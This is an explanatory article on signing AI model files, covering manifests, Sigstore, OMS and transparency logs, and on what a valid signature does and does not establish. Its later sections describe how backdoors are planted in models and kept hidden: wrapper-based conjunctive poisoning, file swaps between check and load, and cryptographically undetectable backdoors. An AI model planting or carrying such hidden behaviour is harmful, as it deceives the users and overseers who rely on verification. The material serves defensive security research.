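# What a Valid Signature on an AI Model Does and Does Not Establish

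## How a model is signed and checked

A digital signature on an AI model is a small piece of data, published with the model's files, that lets anyone check that the files are the ones a named party signed. People who run a model often did not train it. They download it from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where outside developers upload their work, and the copy they get may not be the one the developer released. An intruder may have altered it on the hub, or a stranger may have uploaded it under a familiar name. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes several Hugging Face accounts that have offered "Llama" models. One belongs to Meta, which develops Llama, and others belong to security researchers who wanted to show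 that a model's name does not prove who made it.

DashCamNet, a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA, detects objects in dashboard-camera video. A user following the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* downloads the model from the company's online catalog, NGC, downloads a separate signature file, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs one command. The tool prints "Verification succeeded." What the user can conclude from this message depends on which files the command read, what it compared them with, and how NVIDIA's name came into the check.

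### The files in a release

A model is distributed as a folder of files, called the model artifact. Nearly all of its size comes from the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model computes from a given input. A large language model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A configuration file describes the network that the weights fit into, including the number of layers and the size of each. With the wrong configuration, the model either fails to load or computes something different.

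Language models also need a tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before the model processes them, and turns the model's output back into text. Swapping two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary would change the model's input and output without changing any weights. The chat template is a short script that places a user's message between the markers used in training. It can also insert text that the user never sees, such as standing instructions.

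Some releases include program code that runs on the user's machine, for instance to define an unusual architecture. In some formats, the weights file can also contain code. For example, loading a file in Python's pickle format can execute commands. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes a ban on pickle files among its example rules.

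### From many files to one signature

Signing starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. A small change in the input produces a very different digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can stand in for a file.

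The signing tool computes a digest for every file in the model artifact and writes them into a list, the manifest. For an imaginary small model, with made-up digests cut to eight characters, the manifest might look like this:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b7e02c9 |
| tokenizer.json | d81fa630 |
| chat_template.jinja | 09c3e7b5 |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | a65d1f48 |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 7720be91 |

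The two safetensors files hold the weights. If someone adds a sentence to the chat template, that file's digest changes and no longer matches the third line.

CoSAI gives two reasons for signing a list of files rather than each file. With separate signatures, a user would have to fetch and check many of them, and a tokenizer from one release could be combined with weights from another while every signature remained valid. Listing a separate digest for each file also saves time, because a computer can hash many files at once and can split a very large file into portions to hash in parallel. If a hub offers the same model in several file formats, a user who needs only one can check that part alone.

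The signature itself comes from a key pair, two values that the signer's software generates together. The signer, meaning the party whose key or account stands behind the signature, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check against the public key, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. In symbols, let the files be f₁ to fₙ, with names p₁ to pₙ, and let H be the hash function. The manifest is

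M = (p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ)),

and the signature is σ = Sign(private key, M). Before signing, the tool puts M into a canonical form, a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always give the same bytes to sign. The size of the model has almost no effect on this last step, because the signing operation works on the short list and never on the weights themselves.

The verifier is the person or system that checks the signature before using the model. The verifier has the files on disk, f₁′ to fₙ′, along with M, σ and the public key. The verifier's tool first tests whether Verify(public key, M, σ) succeeds. If it does, the tool hashes the files and tests whether each H(fᵢ′) equals the corresponding digest in M. Any mismatch makes the whole check fail.

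An extra file in the folder also makes the check fail by default, because the files on disk then differ from the signed list. However, the signing tool skips the bookkeeping files of the version-control program Git. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the most widely used signing library, version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore any file that the manifest does not list.

The result also depends on the verification tool. The same change log records a bug in version 1.0 that could make the command-line script print that verification had passed, and exit with a success code, when it had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. NVIDIA advises users to check the tool's digest before installing it, to guard against a tampered copy.

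If a model is signed only at publication, an insider could have changed its files after training and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible. It also recommends verifying as late as possible, ideally just before the model loads into memory. NVIDIA signs its models just before it publishes them.

Checking a large model late can be slow, but much of the delay comes from reading the files a second time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this delay on a platform that downloads models to servers. A separate hashing pass after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, while hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%.

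### Whose key is it?

The mathematics connects a signature to a key but doesn't establish which company or person the key belongs to. There are two common ways to establish that.

The older way relies on a key that the signer keeps for months or years. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the public key, and verifiers store it after checking by some other means that it belongs to the right party. A certificate makes this easier to manage. It is a short document in which a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for identities, states that a public key belongs to a named party and signs that statement with its own key. Another authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. The DashCamNet user's tool determined which key to accept from the certificate file fetched from NVIDIA.

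A long-lived private key needs protection for as long as anyone accepts its signatures, because a thief who copies it can sign any file in the owner's name until verifiers know to reject it. Some signers therefore keep the key inside a hardware device that makes signatures without releasing the key.

Sigstore, a free public service first built for ordinary software, removes the need to keep a private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for models. The signer's software makes a new key pair, and the signer logs in to an existing account. The account provider issues a token confirming the login. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the account, typically for about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest within that time and can then delete the private key. An automated training system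 can sign the same way under its own identity, and the certificate then names a workflow instead of a person.

Sigstore's certificates expire in minutes, but a transparency log lets someone who downloads the model a year later confirm that it was signed while the certificate was valid. The log is a public record to which the operator can add entries, but nobody should be able to remove or alter one unnoticed. The signer submits the signature and certificate to the log and publishes a proof of the log entry alongside the model.

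The proof is short because the log stores its entries as the bottom row of a tree. Each node above that row is the digest of the nodes directly beneath it, so the top digest depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the digests that lie beside the path from that entry to the top, and the verifier recomputes the top digest from the entry and those digests. For a log of a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 digests.

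The log also helps signers detect misuse of their accounts. Anyone who gets into a company's account can obtain a certificate in its name, so the account is what the company needs to protect. The resulting signature leaves a public entry in the log, which the company can find if somebody checks. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the signing library, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a tool to do this automatically.

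With either method, the person checking the model has to state in advance whose signature to accept. For a model signed through Sigstore, they enter the expected account and the provider that runs it, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. For a model signed with a long-lived key, they supply the public key or a trusted certificate. The library has no default signer because no choice would suit everyone.

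### The OMS format

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) gives signers and verifiers a shared, open format for signing a whole model artifact. An OMS signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files and works with any model format. The signature file contains the manifest, the signature over it, and the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate and the proof from the log. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists the options for signing: a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a company's own certificate system, or Sigstore.

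The software came before the specification. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library on April 4. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built the library. The format got its name and specification on June 25. This order caused some trouble because early adopters were already using signatures in a test format, and version 1.0.1 of the library had to restore the ability to read them.

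Version 1.1.1 of the library came out on October 10, 2025. In July 2026 Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon and that version 2 was in preparation. Maruseac told OpenSSF that by then Kaggle's upload software was generating signatures and its servers were checking them. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and the AI developer Cohere as adopters. Checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that signature checks still had to be enforced manually when a server downloaded a model, and proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used serving platform.

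### What can happen to a model before and after signing

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only under a condition they choose. For example, a model that writes code might usually produce sound programs but insert a security flaw whenever the request contains a certain phrase. The person who plants the backdoor may alter the training data, the weights directly, or another file in the release.

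Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and a little over 35 at 4 bits. In GGUF, a file format widely used for quantized models on local machines, common methods divide the weights into small blocks and store each block as short whole-number codes and a scale. The program running the model recovers each weight approximately by multiplying its code by the scale (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

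Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task or a style. It adjusts the existing weights, which takes far less computation than training from scratch.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. Merging needs no further training, but the models usually must have the same architecture.

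Quantization, fine-tuning and merging produce new weights files with new digests, so the original manifest no longer matches and whoever made the change has to sign the new files. This signer is often not the original one. Many of the GGUF files people download come from volunteers who converted a model that a company trained.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. OpenSSF (2026) gives the word's everyday meaning as "a claim about something by someone", and the signature ties the claim to the party that made it. CoSAI sorts attestations about models by whether they cover a model's digest, its provenance (the process and inputs that produced it), or some other property, such as a test score. An ordinary OMS signature is an attestation about digests. Maruseac plans for version 2 to let one file carry the other kinds too, because a model that has gone through many training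 and conversion steps could otherwise come with a few weight files and dozens of attestation files.

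## Analysis of the check: what a valid signature proves

The tool prints "Verification succeeded" for a model such as DashCamNet after running four tests, each of which catches a different kind of false copy. Together, the tests support a precise conclusion that is narrower than the message suggests.

### The four steps

IBM has signed a model in its Granite family through Sigstore and tells users to verify it with Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the expected identity. The tool first verifies the signature on the manifest. It also confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and that, according to the log, the signing happened while the certificate was valid. If anyone has changed the manifest since it was signed, the check fails at this stage.

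Next, the tool compares the account named in the certificate with the one the user entered. Suppose a stranger retrains the Granite model to write insecure code and signs the result with a personal Google account. The signature is mathematically sound, the log entry is real, and the files match their manifest, so the tool rejects this copy only because the accounts differ.

The tool then hashes the files on disk and finally compares the digests with the manifest. This comparison detects an altered byte in the configuration file or a missing file.

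Nearly all of the verification time goes into reading and hashing the files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) found that the rest of the verification takes about 6 milliseconds, even for the largest models tested, and needs no internet connection.

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. IBM warns users to fetch the weights with Git LFS, Git's add-on for large files, before they verify. Without it, the folder can contain small placeholder files instead of the weights, which makes the check fail.

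### The exact proposition

A valid signature establishes the following:

> Someone able to sign as identity A signed a list of digests, and the files that the tool read match that list.

Users normally want to know that the model they are about to run is the one A meant to release. They need five assumptions to infer this from what a valid signature proves.

1. **Nobody else controls A's key or account.** A thief's signature passes exactly as the owner's would. With Sigstore, the user also relies on the account provider and the certificate authority, because either could help an impostor get a certificate in A's name.
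2. **The hash function is sound.** The tool sees only that H(fᵢ′) equals H(fᵢ). It follows that fᵢ′ and fᵢ are the same file only if nobody can construct two files with one digest.
3. **The user expects the right identity.** If the user enters the name of a lookalike account, the lookalike's model passes.
4. **The manifest covers every file that affects the model's behavior.**
5. **The bytes that load into memory are the bytes that the tool hashed.**

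The tool must also work correctly, on a machine that no attacker controls.

The assumption about the hash function is the safest of these. An outsider who wants to replace a signed file has to find a different file with the same digest, which for SHA-256 would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force. A dishonest signer has an easier problem, because they can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together and adjust both until their digests match. That still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The other assumptions depend on people and how they set up their systems, and these assumptions fail much more easily.

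The proposition also does not establish what A knows about the files. The signing tool needs only their digests, so a company can validly sign a model that a contractor trained and that nobody at the company has run.

### Signed claims and true claims

CoSAI treats every signature on a model as a claim by somebody, and gives each of its three kinds of claim a fixed form. In slightly shortened wording, they are:

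| Kind of claim | Form |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has digest D, as attested by identity A |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A |
| General property | Model X has property Q, as attested by identity A |

All three end with "as attested by identity A", and the signature proves only that part. If A signs a statement that a model refused 98% of harmful requests in a safety test, the signature is valid whether the model refused 98%, the model refused 40%, or A never ran the test.

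How far the user can check the rest depends on the kind of claim. Integrity claims are easy to check, since the user has the files and can compute their digests. The user can check a claimed test score by repeating the test, if the questions are public and the user has the hardware. Provenance claims are harder to check because the finished files don't reliably show which data and steps produced them. If A claims to have trained a model only on licensed text, the user usually has to take A's word for it.

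CoSAI's approach makes signers accountable for their claims. Users first decide whether they trust identity A, then check the signature, and then believe the claim. If it turns out to be false, they trust A less in future. This works when false claims are discovered. Users can detect a wrong digest immediately, and repeating a test exposes an inflated score. But a backdoor may stay hidden for as long as the model is in use, so the threat of lost trust is weakest for backdoors, the case in which users rely most on the signer.

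Other parties can sign claims about the same model, which helps somewhat. A testing laboratory could sign a statement of the model's score, and it has less reason to exaggerate than the developer. But its statement is still a claim, and the user has to decide whether to trust the laboratory.

CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data. It also writes, less carefully, that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when something fails. A producer can use a signature to show that a tampered copy isn't its own, but if the original release is faulty, the signature is evidence that the producer released it.

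### Which attacks a signature stops

Meiklejohn and colleagues take a standard map of attacks on software and apply it to models. Training data corresponds roughly to the outside components that go into a program, training to the build, and the trained model to the finished package. Their conference slides list eight points of attack. The table below merges the three that concern training code.

| Attack | Example | Does checking the developer's signature stop it? |
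|---|---|---|
| Change the training code | An intruder edits the code repository | No |
| Compromise something the training depends on | Poisoned data or a tampered software library | No |
| Compromise the training process | An employee interferes with a training run | No |
| Upload a modified model | An intruder uses a stolen hub password | Yes |
| Compromise the model hub | The hub serves altered files | Yes |
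| Lead users to a malicious model | A lookalike account offers "Llama" | Only if users expect the right identity |

The attacks that signing stops are realistic. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names. A hub token doesn't normally let a stranger sign as the account's owner, so a model swapped in with a leaked token would fail the signature check. A model swapped in by a dishonest hub employee would fail for the same reason.

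The remaining attacks happen before anyone signs the model. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. If a company signs the output of a sabotaged training run, the signature is still valid and the signer's identity is correct. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that signing alone gives users "no information about what a model actually does or how it was produced", and propose a way for developers to commit to their training data.

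A valid signature protects against a compromised hub only if the hub is not also the account provider for Sigstore. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could take on this role, which would spare developers a separate login. A compromised hub in that role could issue false login tokens and obtain certificates in its users' names. An altered model signed with such a certificate would pass the check, and only the log would show evidence of the attack.

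An attacker can also delete the signature, which is the easiest way around the check if users run unsigned models as readily as signed ones. Hugging Face users have had little choice but to run unsigned models, since fewer than 2% of the models there used the site's older signing method, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. A missing signature is suspicious only when the developer is known to sign everything.

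### What a log entry adds

The transparency log follows a design that browser makers and certificate authorities adopted for websites. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. An entry in these logs lets a website's owner notice a certificate they never requested, but Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee the certificate is good.

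Suppose a thief takes over a developer's account on Monday and signs a backdoored version of a model. The log accepts the entry because the certificate and signature are in order. On Tuesday, the signature check succeeds for anyone who downloads the model. On Wednesday, the developer reviews the log, finds an unfamiliar entry and warns users. The log shortened the attack, but it did not protect the people who ran the model on Tuesday, and it would have had no effect if the developer had never reviewed it.

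Meiklejohn and colleagues also argue that logging assures users that they are getting the same version as everyone else, rather than one made for them. This assurance, too, depends on someone checking the log. A developer, or a thief with the developer's account, can sign two different sets of files and label both as version 2. Each set passes the check on its own, and the log accepts both entries. Both entries remain public, however, so the developer cannot easily deny having signed two versions.

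### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers make the limits easier to see. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the signer's own release is malicious, for whatever reason, and an independent 1 in 200 chance that someone tampers with the files on the way to the user. Call these p = 0.001 and q = 0.005. Without a signature, the chance that the user ends up with a malicious model is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq = 0.005995,

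or about 0.6%.

Now suppose the user checks the signature and it is valid. If the five assumptions hold, nobody tampered with the files, so q drops to zero. The chance that the signer's release was malicious is still p, because a malicious release passes the check just as an honest one does. The total risk falls from about 0.6% to 0.1%, and all the remaining risk comes from the signer.

The benefit depends heavily on the signer. For a model from an unknown volunteer, p might be 1 in 50. With the same risk of tampering, the total risk starts at about 2.5%, and a valid signature lowers it only to 2%. Signing through Sigstore is free and takes seconds, so the volunteer's signature is hardly a reason to lower p.

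The same calculation can include the chance that an assumption is false. In the first example, adding a 1 in 2,000 chance that a thief made the release with the signer's account raises the risk after a valid signature by half, to about 0.15%.

### Files outside the manifest

A model's output often passes through other programs before anyone reads it. One common kind is a wrapper, a script that builds the prompt, sends it to the model and formats the reply. The wrapper usually reads its settings from a separate file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) tests what an attacker can do with these two files without changing the weights.

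In this attack, a dishonest developer takes a harmless model, adds a modified wrapper and settings file, and uploads the bundle again. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The settings file holds a digest of the wrapper's text and a second digest, which the attacker computed from the marker using a secret key. Each time the program runs, the wrapper recomputes both digests. If both match, it changes the model's reply; otherwise it passes the reply on untouched. Someone who inspects the settings file sees only meaningless strings of characters.

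Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models, including commercial ones accessed over the internet. They kept the change harmless for ethical reasons, mostly adding a visible banner to the reply. On the five models in their main test, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. It barely affected scores on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on a standard test of judging whether a text is positive or negative fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, because the scoring program looked for the answer and ignored the added text.

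Arif and colleagues then repeated the test with partial signing, in which the signature covers the weights but not the wrapper or the settings. The change still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. They attribute success rates below 100% to how programs displayed, parsed and filtered the replies. The signature didn't cause the drop, since it can't affect files it doesn't cover, and they list partial signing among the defenses that don't block the attack.

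They also concede that the attack fails if the developer signs the entire bundle and the user checks all of it when running the model. They argue that this rarely happens on open model hubs, where people treat wrappers and settings as code they can freely edit. Full signing does stop a stranger from repackaging an honest developer's model, but if a dishonest developer signs the whole bundle and the user has chosen to trust that developer, every file matches and the check passes.

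The attack is also somewhat elaborate, because an attacker would need a way to put the secret key in the settings of the machine where the wrapper runs. But the point about signing doesn't depend on the key, since any unsigned script that handles a model's replies can rewrite them without any cryptography.

The default OMS check partly closes this gap because it rejects unlisted files. Its exception for Git's own files is harmless, since running the model doesn't use them. The option to ignore every unlisted file is riskier, and NVIDIA advises strict checking for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned additions. Even strict checking doesn't cover a wrapper the user downloaded from elsewhere, because the wrapper was never in the model's folder.

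### Changes between the check and the load

The tool that checks the signature reads the files before the program that runs the model does. In between, someone with access to the disk can replace a file that has already passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The simplest defense is to check immediately before loading, as CoSAI recommends, and to do so every time.

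For large models that can be slow. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the hashing step on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size of all files (GB) | Hashing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 |

The Mixtral files are between five and six times the size of the gemma files but took about 90 times as long to check. The operating system keeps recently used files in memory, but it has to read files larger than the memory from disk, which is much slower. The largest model took over 32 minutes. An operator who restarts servers often will be tempted to check once and reuse the result, which leaves more time for somebody to change the files after the check.

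Even a check just before loading may not catch every change to the weights. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), while the usual tools hash the weights on the computer's main processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two processors, could alter the weights after the check. The paper proposes hashing on the GPU itself.

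The system in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) loads the weights into GPU memory before hashing them. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, which thousands of small processing units hash in parallel. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and compares that hash with the signed value. Because the check happens after loading, it detects a swap made on the disk or during the transfer.

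The speedup depends on the hash function. With SHA3, hashing on the GPU was up to 269 times as fast as on the main processor. With SHA-256, the usual choice for model signatures, the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times as fast, because modern main processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256. The largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested has 1.6 billion parameters and is under 9 gigabytes, so their results don't show how the method performs on a model hundreds of times larger that runs across many GPUs.

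Sentry also covers less than an ordinary OMS signature. It hashes the weights in GPU memory, but the tokenizer and chat template stay outside the GPU and need a separate check. The digest of the weights in memory differs from the digest of the file they were loaded from, so the signer has to compute and sign both. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own system is secure, and their design covers tampering only until the weights reach the GPU.

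That assumption affects how serious the gap is. Someone who can rewrite files on a server in the seconds before they load can often also replace the verification tool or the program that runs the model. Checking at load time helps most when the attacker can modify the model files but not the server that loads them, for example when many machines read models from one shared drive.

Spoczynski and Melara propose to protect against a compromised server by running the check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. They list this as a future capability that depends on new Intel hardware connecting the isolated area to the GPU. Their sample code also reintroduces the original gap, because it reads the model file once to compute the digest and again to load it. If the file changed between the two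 reads, the check would still pass.

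## Theory: whether signed weights can be certified free of backdoors

If all five assumptions behind a valid signature hold, the verifier has exactly the weights that the signer released. The signer, or somebody with access to the training run, may still have planted a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no efficient examination can determine whether there is a backdoor, even though the verifier can read every number in the model. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

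Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds that its accuracy is good. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved. The company then sells these changes to applicants.

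### What "undetectable" means

In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h̃ and also outputs a secret key. The other takes any input and the key, and returns a very similar input on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from a model h that honest training would have produced. In symbols, for every efficient test A, the difference

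|Pr[A(h) = "clean"] − Pr[A(h̃) = "clean"]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial.

Under this definition, a certification test that passes 99% of honest models also passes almost exactly 99% of backdoored ones. It can reject more backdoored models only by rejecting honest models just as often.

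The result depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as with a model behind a website. A white-box tester also has the weights and, in the version that *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes, the training data. Anyone who has downloaded a signed model is a white-box tester, though usually without the training data.

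### A backdoor that opens to a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures for a purpose unrelated to signing model files. The attacker generates a key pair, puts the public key inside the model and keeps the private key. The altered classifier treats each input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants; and σ, the positions where a signature could go. If the original classifier is h and its two possible answers are +1 and −1, the altered one computes

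h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(public key, (w, y), σ) succeeds, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the result into σ. For a signature of n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

The construction works for any classifier. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered classifier scores the same as the original on any ordinary test. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Examples of triggered inputs don't help, because old signatures don't allow anyone to sign a new message.

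A white-box tester is better off, because the signature-checking part is visible in the network, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide it. Even so, the tester could not produce a single input that triggers the backdoor, so they might have good reason to distrust the model without being able to demonstrate the harm.

Further training does not always destroy such a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy and never changes the vote, so the training algorithm has no direction in which to adjust the weights.

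### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

The white-box proofs cover a much narrower class of models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that produces a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never adjusts them; only the output weights are trained. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

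The attacker chooses a secret list ω, mostly zeros, and draws every g so that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 1.5 or 2.5. Adding ω to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

All the hidden units change sign together, so the weighted sum and the model's answer do too.

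Someone who reads the weights sees only the lists g. To distinguish these lists from honestly generated random ones, they would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, but cryptographers have studied them closely.

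The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data. So a proof that the program ran correctly would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered how the random numbers were chosen.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. In the backdoored network, the random weights vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction. Detecting this is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), another problem researchers believe is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this guarantee is weaker, because a tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

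The key to the random-feature backdoor is the list that the attacker adds to an input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness, which is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the backdoor gives its owner little that other attackers lack.

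### How far the proofs reach

If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient test can accept honest random-feature models and reject all backdoored ones. Therefore, no efficient scanner can reliably certify every kind of model. This limit also applies to formal verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on all inputs. An efficient method that certified honest models of this type as free of nearby misleading inputs would also certify backdoored ones.

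Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude more broadly that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. They prove this for every classifier when the tester can only query the model, but only for the two families above when the tester has the weights. A verifier could refuse to use models from those families.

The proofs concern backdoors that an expert built specifically to be hidden, so they don't show that the backdoors found in practice are undetectable. Most backdoors in the research literature come from poisoned training data, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that these usually leave traces in the model.

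An attacker can also put a backdoor in the network's structure instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after the experimenters erased the weights and retrained the network on clean data. The success rate of a conventional backdoor fell below 2%. An examination that covers only the weights can therefore miss a structural backdoor.

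### Extensions to deeper networks

In three papers from 2026, researchers try to bring the theory closer to the networks people use. Bogdanov and colleagues prove their result for networks of any depth if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then changes the input considerably but barely changes the output. The attacker could use this to make a system that compares outputs match two different images. Without z, finding such a pair would require solving a hard lattice problem.

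Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains little from studying the weights. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, that is about 1%. An honest developer could use the same technique to prove authorship, since only the party that trained the model would know z. Unlike a signature file, this evidence would be part of the weights.

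*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add a backdoor to a finished image classifier. The method makes small changes along secret directions in the classifier's last layers and covers them with random noise. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked over 93% of the time. The paper proves that telling the backdoored model from the clean model with the same kind of noise is as hard as sparse PCA.

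Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce the noisy clean model in this comparison. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noisy model gives the same answers as the clean one, so a sound detector has to accept it. That answers the objection for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a cautious verifier could refuse models with unexplained noise and tolerate some false alarms. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a verifier who knew the clean model's accuracy might notice.

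Eggen and colleagues avoid added noise by amplifying a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested the method on two common types of image classifier but only conjecture that it is undetectable. They also assume the defender has no clean model for comparison. Both attacks alter a finished model, so checking the altered model against the developer's signature on the clean version detects them, unless the developer is the attacker.

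### Language models

The strongest white-box result for language models depends on a condition that ordinary models don't meet. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor if honest training ends with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in this result must contain scrambled circuits.

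Eggen and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and co-authors, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. No efficient search can find the backdoor's trigger, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't hide that the model contains something unusual.

Obfuscation also limits defenders who try to recognize triggers as they arrive instead of inspecting the model beforehand. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against these attacks is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. When computing power is realistically limited, defense is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

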